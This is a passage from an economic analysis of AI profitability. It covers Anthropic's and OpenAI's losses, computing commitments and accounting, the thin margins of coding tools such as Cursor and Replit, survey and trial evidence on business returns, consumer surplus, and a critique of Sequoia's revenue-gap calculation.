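| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In year 4 the developer spends no more on training than it did the year before, and its loss turns into a large profit. If each model earns *r* times its training cost after inference costs, and training costs multiply by *g* each year, the developer makes a profit whenever *r* is greater than *g*. In this example *r* is 2, and *g* is 4 until the last year, when it falls to 1.

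This is a good reason not to conclude too much from one year's loss, but the argument depends on how long each model sells. If a rival's better model halved the revenue in year 3, the $4 billion model would bring in $6 billion, cost $2 billion to run and only break even. A developer whose models all only broke even could never make a profit without spending less on training.

Anthropic seems to have earned back what it spent on computing for its past models. Judging by its quarterly figures, it probably spent $7–8 billion on computing in 2025, and it spent another $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.9 billion left after direct costs. This is more than it spent on all computing, including inference, from January 2025 through March 2026, though it also had to pay its researchers.

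### Is training an investment or a running cost?

Companies spread the cost of a factory over many years, but a developer normally records the cost of training as an expense straight away. This would make a growing developer look much less profitable than it is if its models earned money for many years, but if they last only months, training is more like a recurring cost, such as a shop's spending on stock.

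The evidence suggests that a model earns most of its revenue for only a short time. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This does not prove that revenue would collapse if Anthropic stopped training, because many customers would have stayed with the old model if nothing better had come out. But a better model nearly always does come out, from a competitor if not from Anthropic. A developer that stopped training while its competitors continued would save a lot of money for a few months and then probably lose many of its customers.

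Anthropic is growing so fast that the choice of accounting method can turn its loss into a profit. About $6.5 billion of its computing in the first half of 2026 was not a direct cost of sales, and presumably most of that went to training and experiments. If Anthropic instead counted each half-year's training as an expense of the next half-year, the training expense for the first half of 2026 would be perhaps $3.5 billion, and an operating loss of $0.7 billion would become a profit of about $2 billion.

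That profit would exist only because spending on training is growing. Once spending levels off, both methods give the same result, and a developer whose models last six months has to pay for a new model out of each half-year's sales. The current level of training spending is therefore closer to a running cost, and only the yearly increase looks much like an investment.

### The $80.7 billion loss

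Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest that any company has recorded for a half-year. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for shares that are now worth $500, the company records a debt of $500 and a loss of $400, although it has paid out no money. Existing shareholders bear a cost, because the lender gets shares for less than they are worth, but the revaluation loss does not measure whether Anthropic's sales cover its computing bill.

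Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company has used little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion. Its revenue since the start of 2023 came to about $21 billion, so customers had covered roughly two-thirds of its spending and investors the rest. Slok's argument that investors are paying for the boom does not fit Anthropic well, at least through June.

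### The price of renting at short notice

In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). These figures replace the revenue of $16.8 billion and margin of 11% that news organisations reported in October.

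Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two costs, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that cost, the operating margin would have been about 8%, the same as in the second quarter. The other was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than similar computing under its multi-year contracts.

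Ornn Data estimates that a five-year lease costs 54% as much per hour as a one-month lease. With that discount on its short-term contracts, Anthropic would have saved $2.3 billion, or 14 cents of every dollar of revenue, and made an operating profit. The true saving is probably smaller, because some of those contracts must last longer than a month. Even so, this is good evidence that scarcity prices can push a developer from profit into loss.

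Anthropic's own prices were falling at the same time. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% in the quarter instead of 47%.

### Why OpenAI loses so much more

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion. OpenAI's margin improved because its revenue grew faster than its loss, but each extra dollar of revenue still came with $1.24 of extra spending, compared with 95 cents at Anthropic.

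Anthropic's adjusted profit in the quarter was $2.5 billion, which was about $13.4 billion better than OpenAI's result. Anthropic took in $7 billion more revenue and spent $6.4 billion less.

The companies count revenue differently, but this cannot explain the gap in profit, because switching methods changes revenue and costs by the same amount. When Anthropic sells through a cloud platform, it records the full price as revenue and the platform's share as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The accounting method matters more when comparing the companies' size. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes the controversy when OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full.

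OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The payments to Microsoft came to about $1.30 for each dollar of revenue, though some of that may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than spending on computing. Anthropic was no better at covering its computing bill that year, spending roughly $1.60 on computing per dollar of revenue. But its revenue grew faster. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year before, while OpenAI's was almost three times.

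The most likely reason is that they have different customers. Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from customers, mostly businesses, who pay for what they use, so using more computing to serve customers nearly always brings in more money. OpenAI serves a very large number of people who pay nothing. It began showing them ads in February, but by August the ads brought in only about $1 billion a year, or 2.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Anthropic with the better business model and calls OpenAI unfocused. OpenAI has since moved toward business customers, winning some with steep price cuts, and businesses now provide more than half of its revenue.

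High prices for computing cannot be the main cause of OpenAI's loss. If 70% of its third-quarter spending went on computing, a one-third fall in the price would save OpenAI $4.9 billion and still leave it with a loss of about $6 billion. The contrast with Anthropic supports this conclusion, since Anthropic also rents most of its computing from the large cloud companies. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic relies more on Google's and Amazon's own chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's.

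### Zhipu and SpaceX

Smaller developers have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and a gross margin of 50%. It spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research, around 70% of it on computing, so its gross profit covered about 6% of its research spending. Zhipu is a young company, so these figures may be out of date. At that time Anthropic was also spending far more on computing than it took in. To get out of that position, as Anthropic has since done, Zhipu would have to grow enormously or train much more cheaply than its American rivals.

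SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, also makes money by renting out computing capacity. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis under a deal that runs to May 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX's decision to rent the site to a rival suggests that it expected to earn less by using the chips for its own models.

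### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Some of these are take-or-pay contracts. Published totals vary widely because they count different contracts:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $441bn | the part of seven large infrastructure deals that Anthropic cannot cancel (Tully) |
| $475bn | purchases of cloud computing from its main partners (Herrera and Kahn) |
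| $630bn | the seven infrastructure deals in full (Tully) |
| about $800bn | purchases and equipment leases in the October prospectus (Mowshowitz) |
| $895.4bn | all purchases and leases in the November amendment, including deals from after September |

The $895.4 billion figure for Anthropic's commitments is the newest and most complete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the payment schedule. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

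The revenue that Anthropic needs to carry them depends on how much of each dollar it can spend on computing:

| Share of revenue spent on computing | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| 48%, as in the second quarter of 2026 | $242bn |
| 60% | $194bn |
| 75% | $155bn |

If computing took 75% of revenue, Anthropic would need to keep all its other costs below 25% to avoid an operating loss, and in the second quarter they were 44%. Williams (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

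Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To average $242 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, it would have to grow steadily by about 54% a year, or 11% a quarter. Few other companies grow that fast, but Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in its latest quarter, its slowest of 2026.

About $213.8 billion of the total is not a firm commitment, because it belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that begin only if certain conditions are met. If that amount is spread evenly over the years, excluding it would reduce the revenue needed at 48% to about $184 billion. But the total also leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed dollar amount.

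If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. It would owe $447.5 billion for computing and spend perhaps $68 billion on other things, leaving it about $227 billion short. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then announced the sale of 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these come to $226 billion, so Anthropic could just about survive four years without growth, but it would then have no money left and almost $450 billion of commitments still to come. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, it would run out of money well before 2030.

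Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly, because much of it comes from customers who can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue. By June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum for several years.

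Fixed computing costs make a fall in sales much more damaging. For every $100 of revenue in the second quarter, Anthropic spent $48 on computing and $44 on everything else. If revenue fell by 20% and other spending stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $2 if its computing bill also fell by 20%, but $12 if the bill stayed at $48.

Despite this risk, long contracts can be a sensible bet. If reserving capacity for five years costs 54% as much per hour as renting it at short notice, a developer saves money by reserving any capacity that it expects to need more than 54% of the time. But that assumes the short-term price stays high. If demand for AI weakened, Anthropic would have spare capacity just as short-term rents fell, and it would have trouble renting that capacity out for what it had agreed to pay.

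## Do businesses that build on or use AI models profit from them?

Application firms, which build other companies' AI models into their own products, often have much lower gross margins than ordinary software companies. Businesses that use AI in their own work report time savings far more often than higher profits. Individuals, many of whom use AI for free, may gain the most for what they pay.

### Coding tools sell a costly product cheaply

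A company that sells an AI coding tool has to buy or produce computing every time a customer uses it, while an ordinary software company spends almost nothing to serve one more customer. Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* gives gross margins of 23% for Replit and 35% for Lovable, two services that build software from a user's description, compared with 70–90% for pure software.

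Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, did worse while growing even faster. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reports a gross margin of −23% for the quarter to January 2026. Cursor's annualised revenue doubled from about $1 billion to $2 billion around that time. That suggests quarterly revenue of perhaps $375 million and a gross loss of about $85 million, before research and sales costs. By April its gross margin was slightly above zero.

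Replit's margin moved between −14% and 36% during 2025, according to The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*. Its annualised revenue rose from $2 million to $144 million in about a year after it launched a coding agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. But its spending on AI models rose too. Replit's chief executive said in May 2026, in TechCrunch's *Replit's Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal*, that the company had had a positive gross margin for over a year, partly because it charged slightly more. Both accounts can be true only if the months with a negative margin came early in 2025.

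Some of these margins may be overstated, because some startups record part of their spending on AI models as marketing, according to The Information. If a company has $100 of revenue and spends $70 on model access for paying customers and $30 on access for people trying the product, its gross margin is 30% if it counts the trials as marketing and zero if it doesn't, though its total loss is the same.

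### A $20 subscription with light and heavy users

Much of the difficulty in making a profit comes from charging a flat fee for a product whose cost depends on use. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month for a coding tool. Eighty light users each need $5 of model access a month, and 20 heavy users each need $60. The company takes in $2,000 a month and spends $1,600 on model access, three-quarters of it for the heavy users.

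Then the company adds an agent that can work for hours without supervision. The light users' needs barely change, but each heavy user now needs $120 of model access. The table shows the result and three possible responses.

| | Revenue | Cost of model access | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | $2,000 | $1,600 | $400 | 20% |
| After the agent | $2,000 | $2,800 | −$800 | −40% |
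| Fee rises to $30 and half the light users leave | $1,800 | $2,600 | −$800 | −44% |
| $20 fee includes $20 of use, with extra use sold at cost | $4,000 | $2,800 | $1,200 | 30% |
| $20 flat fee, with 80% of the work moved to a model that costs 80% less | $2,000 | $1,008 | $992 | 50% |

Raising the flat fee doesn't help here because it drives away the light users, whose fees were covering everyone else's costs. Charging for use ends the loss, but all of the profit then comes from the light users, who each pay for $15 of access they don't use. If the heavy users cut back to $20 of use instead of paying extra, revenue falls to $2,000 and the margin rises to 60%, but profit is still $1,200. A rival could then take the light users by offering them a cheaper plan.

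GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, made this change to its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2026. GitHub (2026) called the old pricing "no longer sustainable", explaining that a quick question and a session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, which customers spend at each model's published price. According to Developpez.com's *Combien coûte l'IA ?* (2026), some users said they had used up a month's credits in a day, which suggests that GitHub had been subsidising them heavily.

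GitHub doesn't publish Copilot's margin, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how much the new pricing improved it. The new plans let companies pool their employees' credits, which works against GitHub because heavy users can spend what light users leave over. If all 100 people in the example worked for one company, it would have $2,000 of pooled credits and pay another $800 for extra use. The seller would spend all $2,800 on model access and earn nothing, unless it paid less than the published price. GitHub probably gets a discount, or runs some models at cost on Microsoft's equipment.

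Flat fees lasted so long partly because customers dislike unpredictable bills. Microsoft decided to make usage-based billing the default for new Microsoft 365 Copilot Business subscriptions bought through resellers, but it delayed the start from November to December 2026 and added a default spending limit for each user (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*).

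### Buying from a competitor

Anthropic, Cursor's main supplier, also became its main competitor. In Cursor's early days, its purchases made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited in 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Anthropic then released its own coding tool, Claude Code, which its executives had privately described to Cursor's managers as more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

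A supplier in this position has a large cost advantage. Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was probably between 75% and 85%, so model access worth $120 at published prices costs it $18 to $30 to provide. If a heavy user on a $20 plan consumes that much, a company paying published prices loses $100, while Anthropic's result ranges from a $2 gain to a $10 loss. Cursor may have had a discount, but it would have needed a very large one to match Anthropic's costs. Anthropic also has to recover its training costs, but it can do so partly from what its competitors pay for its models.

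Cursor responded by building its own model. 鲍 describes an urgent all-staff meeting in January 2026 at which the chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had to do so. Cursor makes its Composer models by taking Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and training it further for programming. This is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivals the coding ability of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at a fraction of the price.

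TechCrunch's *Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation* attributes the improvement in Cursor's margin to its Composer model and cheaper outside models. That is plausible, since the margin turned positive within months of Composer's release in November 2025. But Cursor's mix of customers was also changing. Sacra estimates that large companies provided about 60% of its revenue by April 2026. Cursor made money on them and lost money on individual developers, so a shift towards large companies would have raised the average margin even without cheaper models.

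SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 under an option that valued Cursor at $60 billion. Cursor (2026) says that SpaceX's accelerators will let it build stronger models that cost less to run. 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* treats the sale as proof that even a very successful application firm can't become independent of the model developers. That seems right about Cursor, but its owners profited greatly from selling a business that had barely begun to earn a gross profit. SpaceX presumably paid for Cursor's customers, its data on how programmers work, and its growth.

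### Established software companies have more to fall back on

Older software companies have so far kept high gross margins while adding AI. Adobe's was about 88% in 2022 and 89% in 2025. Salesforce's rose from about 73% in the year to January 2023 to 77% two years later. These figures predate most of the growth in long-running agents and cover whole companies, whose customers still pay mainly for ordinary software.

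A software company with an 85% margin that gets a tenth of its revenue from an AI product with a 25% margin still reports an overall margin of 79%. Its AI product may be no better a business than Replit's, but the company can afford to wait for models to get cheaper, and it may need the product just to keep customers from leaving.

### Did 95% of companies get nothing from AI?

Most companies that buy AI hope to do their existing work faster or better, not to resell it. The best-known figure on their returns comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. The paper concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return on generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of spending.

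Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences. Of the organisations studied, 60% had considered a tool built or adapted for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The remaining 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, which is a reasonable rate for a new technology. About 40% of organisations had deployed a general chatbot, but the researchers thought these mainly helped individual workers and did little for profit.

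The sample is also small, so five per cent is about three of the 52 organisations. The researchers did not choose the 52 at random, and even if they had, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. They looked for results within roughly six months of a pilot, and much of their evidence comes from interviews rather than company accounts. NANDA also develops the kind of agent technology that the report recommends. The figure is decent evidence that many early corporate projects stalled, but a poor estimate of how many companies benefit from AI.

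### Larger surveys and company accounts

Better surveys also find small effects, though not a general failure. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples chosen to represent each country's firms. About 70% of the firms used AI. More than 80% reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

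Many of these firms used AI very little. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter of them never used it. A firm counts as a user even if it has bought only a few subscriptions, which are unlikely to change its profits.

PwC's *Global CEO Survey* of January 2026 asked 4,454 chief executives directly about AI's effect on revenue and costs. Of these, 12% said AI had both raised revenue and lowered costs over the previous year and 56% said it had done neither, which leaves about a third who reported one of the two. These results are much more favourable than NANDA's 5%, but a chief executive's opinion that AI raised revenue is weak evidence that it did.

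In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) linked survey answers from more than 12,000 European firms to their financial records. Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate its effect. They therefore matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption of AI to predict the European firm's. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no loss of jobs. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, as did firms that also spent on training and software.

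A 4% gain in output per worker is substantial, but the benefit may go to workers or customers instead of owners. The study covers all kinds of AI, not only language models, and its method works only if American adoption has no other connection to the European firms' productivity. Industries that were booming in both the US and Europe could violate that assumption.

Danish data suggest a smaller effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, then linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. It did not measure profit, so employers might have kept some of the gain, but the gain from saving 3% of working time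 is small.

### Large gains on single tasks

Experiments often find much larger effects, because they measure the work that AI is best at. Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access completed about 26% more coding tasks, though the estimate was imprecise. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their employer gradually gave them an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more.

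Results vary a lot with the worker and the task. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use AI, although they believed that it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out that AI had no effect.

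METR thought these newer figures understated the gain. Many programmers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they were unwilling to do them without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. This unwillingness makes controlled trials harder to run as the tools improve, so most published trials tested AI much weaker than the agents now on sale.

### From saved time to profit

Saving time on one task may do little for a whole company. If programmers spend 30% of their week writing code and AI cuts that time by a third, they save 10% of the week. If programmers' pay is a fifth of the company's costs, the saving is worth at most 2% of costs. The company gets that 2% only if it pays for fewer hours or uses the extra time to produce more; otherwise the programmers just have a slightly lighter workload.

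*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Workers with access who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. They did not spend noticeably less time in meetings or take on different tasks. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need other people's agreement to change who attends which meeting.

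Companies often have to reorganise before they profit from a new technology. They retrain staff, clean up their data and redesign jobs, and their accounts record most of that work as a cost with no matching asset. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern, in which measured productivity falls and later rises, the productivity J-curve. McElheran and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern among American manufacturers that adopted earlier kinds of AI. A survey that asks about returns after six months will reach many companies while their measured productivity is still down. But a company could give the same explanation for a project that will never be profitable, so the J-curve is a convincing explanation for low returns only if later surveys show gains.

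Baslandze and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found that the productivity gains they perceived from AI were larger than the gains implied by their firms' revenue and employment. The researchers think that revenue may take time to catch up. The same gap would appear if the executives were overestimating their gains, much as METR's programmers misjudged their own speed.

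AI can cut a firm's costs without raising its profit, because competition can pass the savings on to customers. Suppose every firm in an industry spends $90 to provide a service and charges $100. AI cuts the cost to $80, the firms undercut each other, and the price falls to $90. Each firm still earns $10, and customers get the whole saving. An executive who compares profit before and after would conclude that AI brought no return. But a firm that had not adopted AI would earn nothing, because it would still spend $90 and could charge only $90.

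So the answer depends on the comparison. In this industry, a study could correctly find that AI was worth $10 per customer by comparing adopters with non-adopters, or that it was worth nothing by measuring the industry's total profit.

### What users gain without paying for it

Much of the benefit from AI never appears as anyone's revenue. It goes to users as consumer surplus, which is the value they get from a product minus what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $30 for help with a tax form and gets it free from a chatbot gains $30, but no company's sales rise and national accounts don't record the gain.

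Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated this surplus by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Across 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, while the main developers took in roughly $7 billion in revenue from American users. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

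These amounts are rough and probably too high, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. They also include some value from using AI at work, which overlaps with the gains to employers. Challapally and colleagues found that workers at more than 90% of the companies they studied used personal AI accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. If an employee finishes early because of a chatbot that the employer doesn't know about, the benefit won't appear in the company's financial accounts.

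The $98 a month is the value of all generative AI tools together, so it doesn't show that developers could charge that much. A person who lost access to ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude, so they might pay at most a few dollars for ChatGPT alone. Competition between similar products turns much of the value into consumer surplus. A large surplus is good evidence that AI is useful, but sellers can't use it to pay for data centres unless they find a way to collect some of it, for example through advertising.

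### How much would cheaper computing help?

Cursor's negative margin can be used to test whether hardware prices cause application firms' losses. Its margin was −23%, so its direct costs were $123 for every $100 of revenue. Suppose all $123 went to Anthropic, which spent 72% of its revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026, and that half of this computing bill paid for hardware. If hardware prices had been a third lower, which is about what Nvidia's pre-boom mark-up would imply, and Anthropic had passed on the whole saving, Cursor's costs would have fallen by about $15 and its margin would have risen to about −8%.

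Even with that large improvement, Cursor would still have lost money on every sale. Its actual margin improved by more than this within a few months, even though hardware was getting more expensive, because it used cheaper models and sold more to large companies. Flat pricing and competition from its own supplier contributed to its losses at least as much as the price of chips did.

Application firms may also be unable to keep such savings. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, which it attributed to running the model more efficiently, not to a greater supply of computing. Within three weeks Replit had made Luna the default for its $20 and $100 plans, in a mode that doesn't use up subscribers' limited budgets (Forlini 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). Replit probably saved money on work that it moved from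 more expensive models, but it passed at least part of the price cut on to its customers. Competitors such as Lovable and Cursor can buy cheap models too, so Replit may have had little choice.

The price of a simple subscription rarely stops companies that use AI internally from profiting from it. GitHub charges businesses $19 a month for each Copilot user, or $228 a year. For an employee who costs $50 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if it saves five hours of useful work a year. A company that gets no return at that price would probably get none if the tool were free, because the time and disruption of reorganising matter more than the subscription price.

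If a programmer who costs $200,000 a year uses $2,000 of model access a month on agents that run for hours, output has to rise by 12% to cover the bill. Again assuming that hardware accounts for half of the computing bill, it made up only about a quarter of what Anthropic's customers paid by the second quarter of 2026. If hardware cost a third less, the programmer's bill would therefore fall by about 8%, and the necessary gain in output would fall from 12% to 11%. Choosing a cheaper model for routine work could save much more, as Replit's and Cursor's customers have found.

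## Is enough money coming from final customers to pay for the investment?

By a rough count, final customers will pay about $155 billion for AI in 2026, less than half the amount needed to cover a year's share of the investment. Their payments have about tripled in a year, so the shortfall alone doesn't prove that companies have built too much. But Nvidia now supports some of its own customers with investments and guarantees, and much of the cloud companies' future revenue depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

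### Sequoia's calculation

In September 2023 David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, estimated in *AI's $200B Question* that customers would have to spend $200 billion on AI to justify one year's purchases of Nvidia's chips. He started with Nvidia's sales of accelerators, which were heading for $50 billion a year. He doubled that to include the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the company using the chips could keep half its revenue as a margin.

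Cahn has repeated the calculation every year. In the table, Nvidia's sales for 2024 to July 2026 are worked back from Cahn's totals. The last row applies Cahn's calculation to the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter.

| | Nvidia's sales, yearly rate | Whole data centre | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50bn | $100bn | $200bn |
| June 2024 | $150bn | $300bn | $600bn |
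| June 2025 | $210bn | $420bn | $840bn |
| July 2026 | $375bn | $750bn | $1.5tn |
| August–October 2026 | $430bn | $861bn | $1.7tn |

In 2023 Cahn compared the $200 billion with a deliberately generous guess at AI revenue. He allowed $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and $1 billion for OpenAI. The total of $71 billion left a "hole" of more than $125 billion. Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* put the hole at $500 billion in 2024.

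### Are the two doublings right?

Cahn originally justified the first doubling by the cost of energy, but energy for current chips costs far less than the chips themselves. A Blackwell accelerator that costs $50,000 and draws 2 kilowatts uses about $1,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over six years that is about $8,400, or a sixth of the purchase price. The 2024 version adds buildings and backup generators, and notes that Nvidia had also told investors that chips were half of the total cost.

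Huang's more recent figures put Nvidia's share of the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about two-thirds, so the multiplier should now be 1.5 instead of 2. But Nvidia's sales also exclude data centres that run on other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) expects the method's underestimate to grow, both for this reason and because memory has become so expensive.

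These two errors seem to roughly cancel. Cahn also tried starting from the hyperscalers' expected data centre spending in 2026, about $750 billion, and got the same result. Akimitsu similarly estimates total AI investment that year at $765 billion, but that estimate also starts from Nvidia's expected sales, so it adds little independent support.

The second doubling is harder to defend. In 2023 the 50% margin was entirely for the company using the chips, and Cahn noted that the cloud company would need its own margin on top. By 2026 the same 50% had to cover both companies' margins. Anthropic spent $48 of every $100 of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If its cloud suppliers kept 39% of that, as AWS does on average, $29 went on running and paying for data centres. Revenue would then have to be 3.4 times the data-centre cost, and the requirement in the last row would be $2.9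 trillion.

That is probably too high, since a cloud company can earn a fair return on a margin below 39%. The requirement is $1.3 trillion with a first multiplier of 1.5 and a second of 2. Different multipliers could raise or lower the requirement a lot, but $1.7 trillion is a reasonable middle figure for what it measures.

### One year's revenue and several years' equipment

The bigger problem is that the comparison sets a single year's revenue, $71 billion, against Cahn's $200 billion of "lifetime revenue", which is everything that customers will ever pay to use one year's chips. Other writers have dropped this distinction. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, says that Cahn called for $600 billion in annual revenue.

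If the equipment bought in one year lasts five years and earns the same amount each year, $1.7 trillion over its life is about $344 billion a year.

The comparison works only if companies buy the same amount of equipment every year for five years. Five years' purchases are then earning at once, and each year's purchases bring in a fifth of their lifetime revenue annually, so total yearly revenue has to equal the revenue that one year's purchases need over their lifetime. If spending stayed at its current rate, customers would need to pay $1.7 trillion a year by about 2031. Cahn's calculation describes 2031 quite well, but it is misleading about 2026.

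Cahn also adds up the yearly requirements since ChatGPT's launch and gets about $3 trillion. Spreading each of the four requirements from 2023 to 2026 over five years gives a total of about $630 billion a year once all of that equipment is running.

### Why good investments can look bad

Suppose each $100 of chips returns $30 a year for five years, starting the year after purchase. The buyer gets back $150 in total, a return of about 15% a year. Suppose also that purchases double each year until the third year and then stay level, and that the seller has an operating margin of 60%, close to what the leading hardware makers earn.

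| Year | Purchases | Seller's profit | Buyers' receipts | Buyers' cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 30 | −170 |
| 3 | 400 | 240 | 90 | −310 |
| 4 | 400 | 240 | 210 | −190 |
| 5 | 400 | 240 | 330 | −70 |
| 6 | 400 | 240 | 450 | 50 |
| 7 | 400 | 240 | 540 | 140 |
| 8 | 400 | 240 | 600 | 200 |

In year 3 the buyers spend 400 and receive 90, although every purchase they have made will pay off. Over the life of the equipment, the seller earns 60 on each 100 of sales and the buyer earns 50. But in year 3 the seller reports a profit of 240 and the buyers report 30 after five-year depreciation, which makes it look as if the seller takes nearly all the profit.

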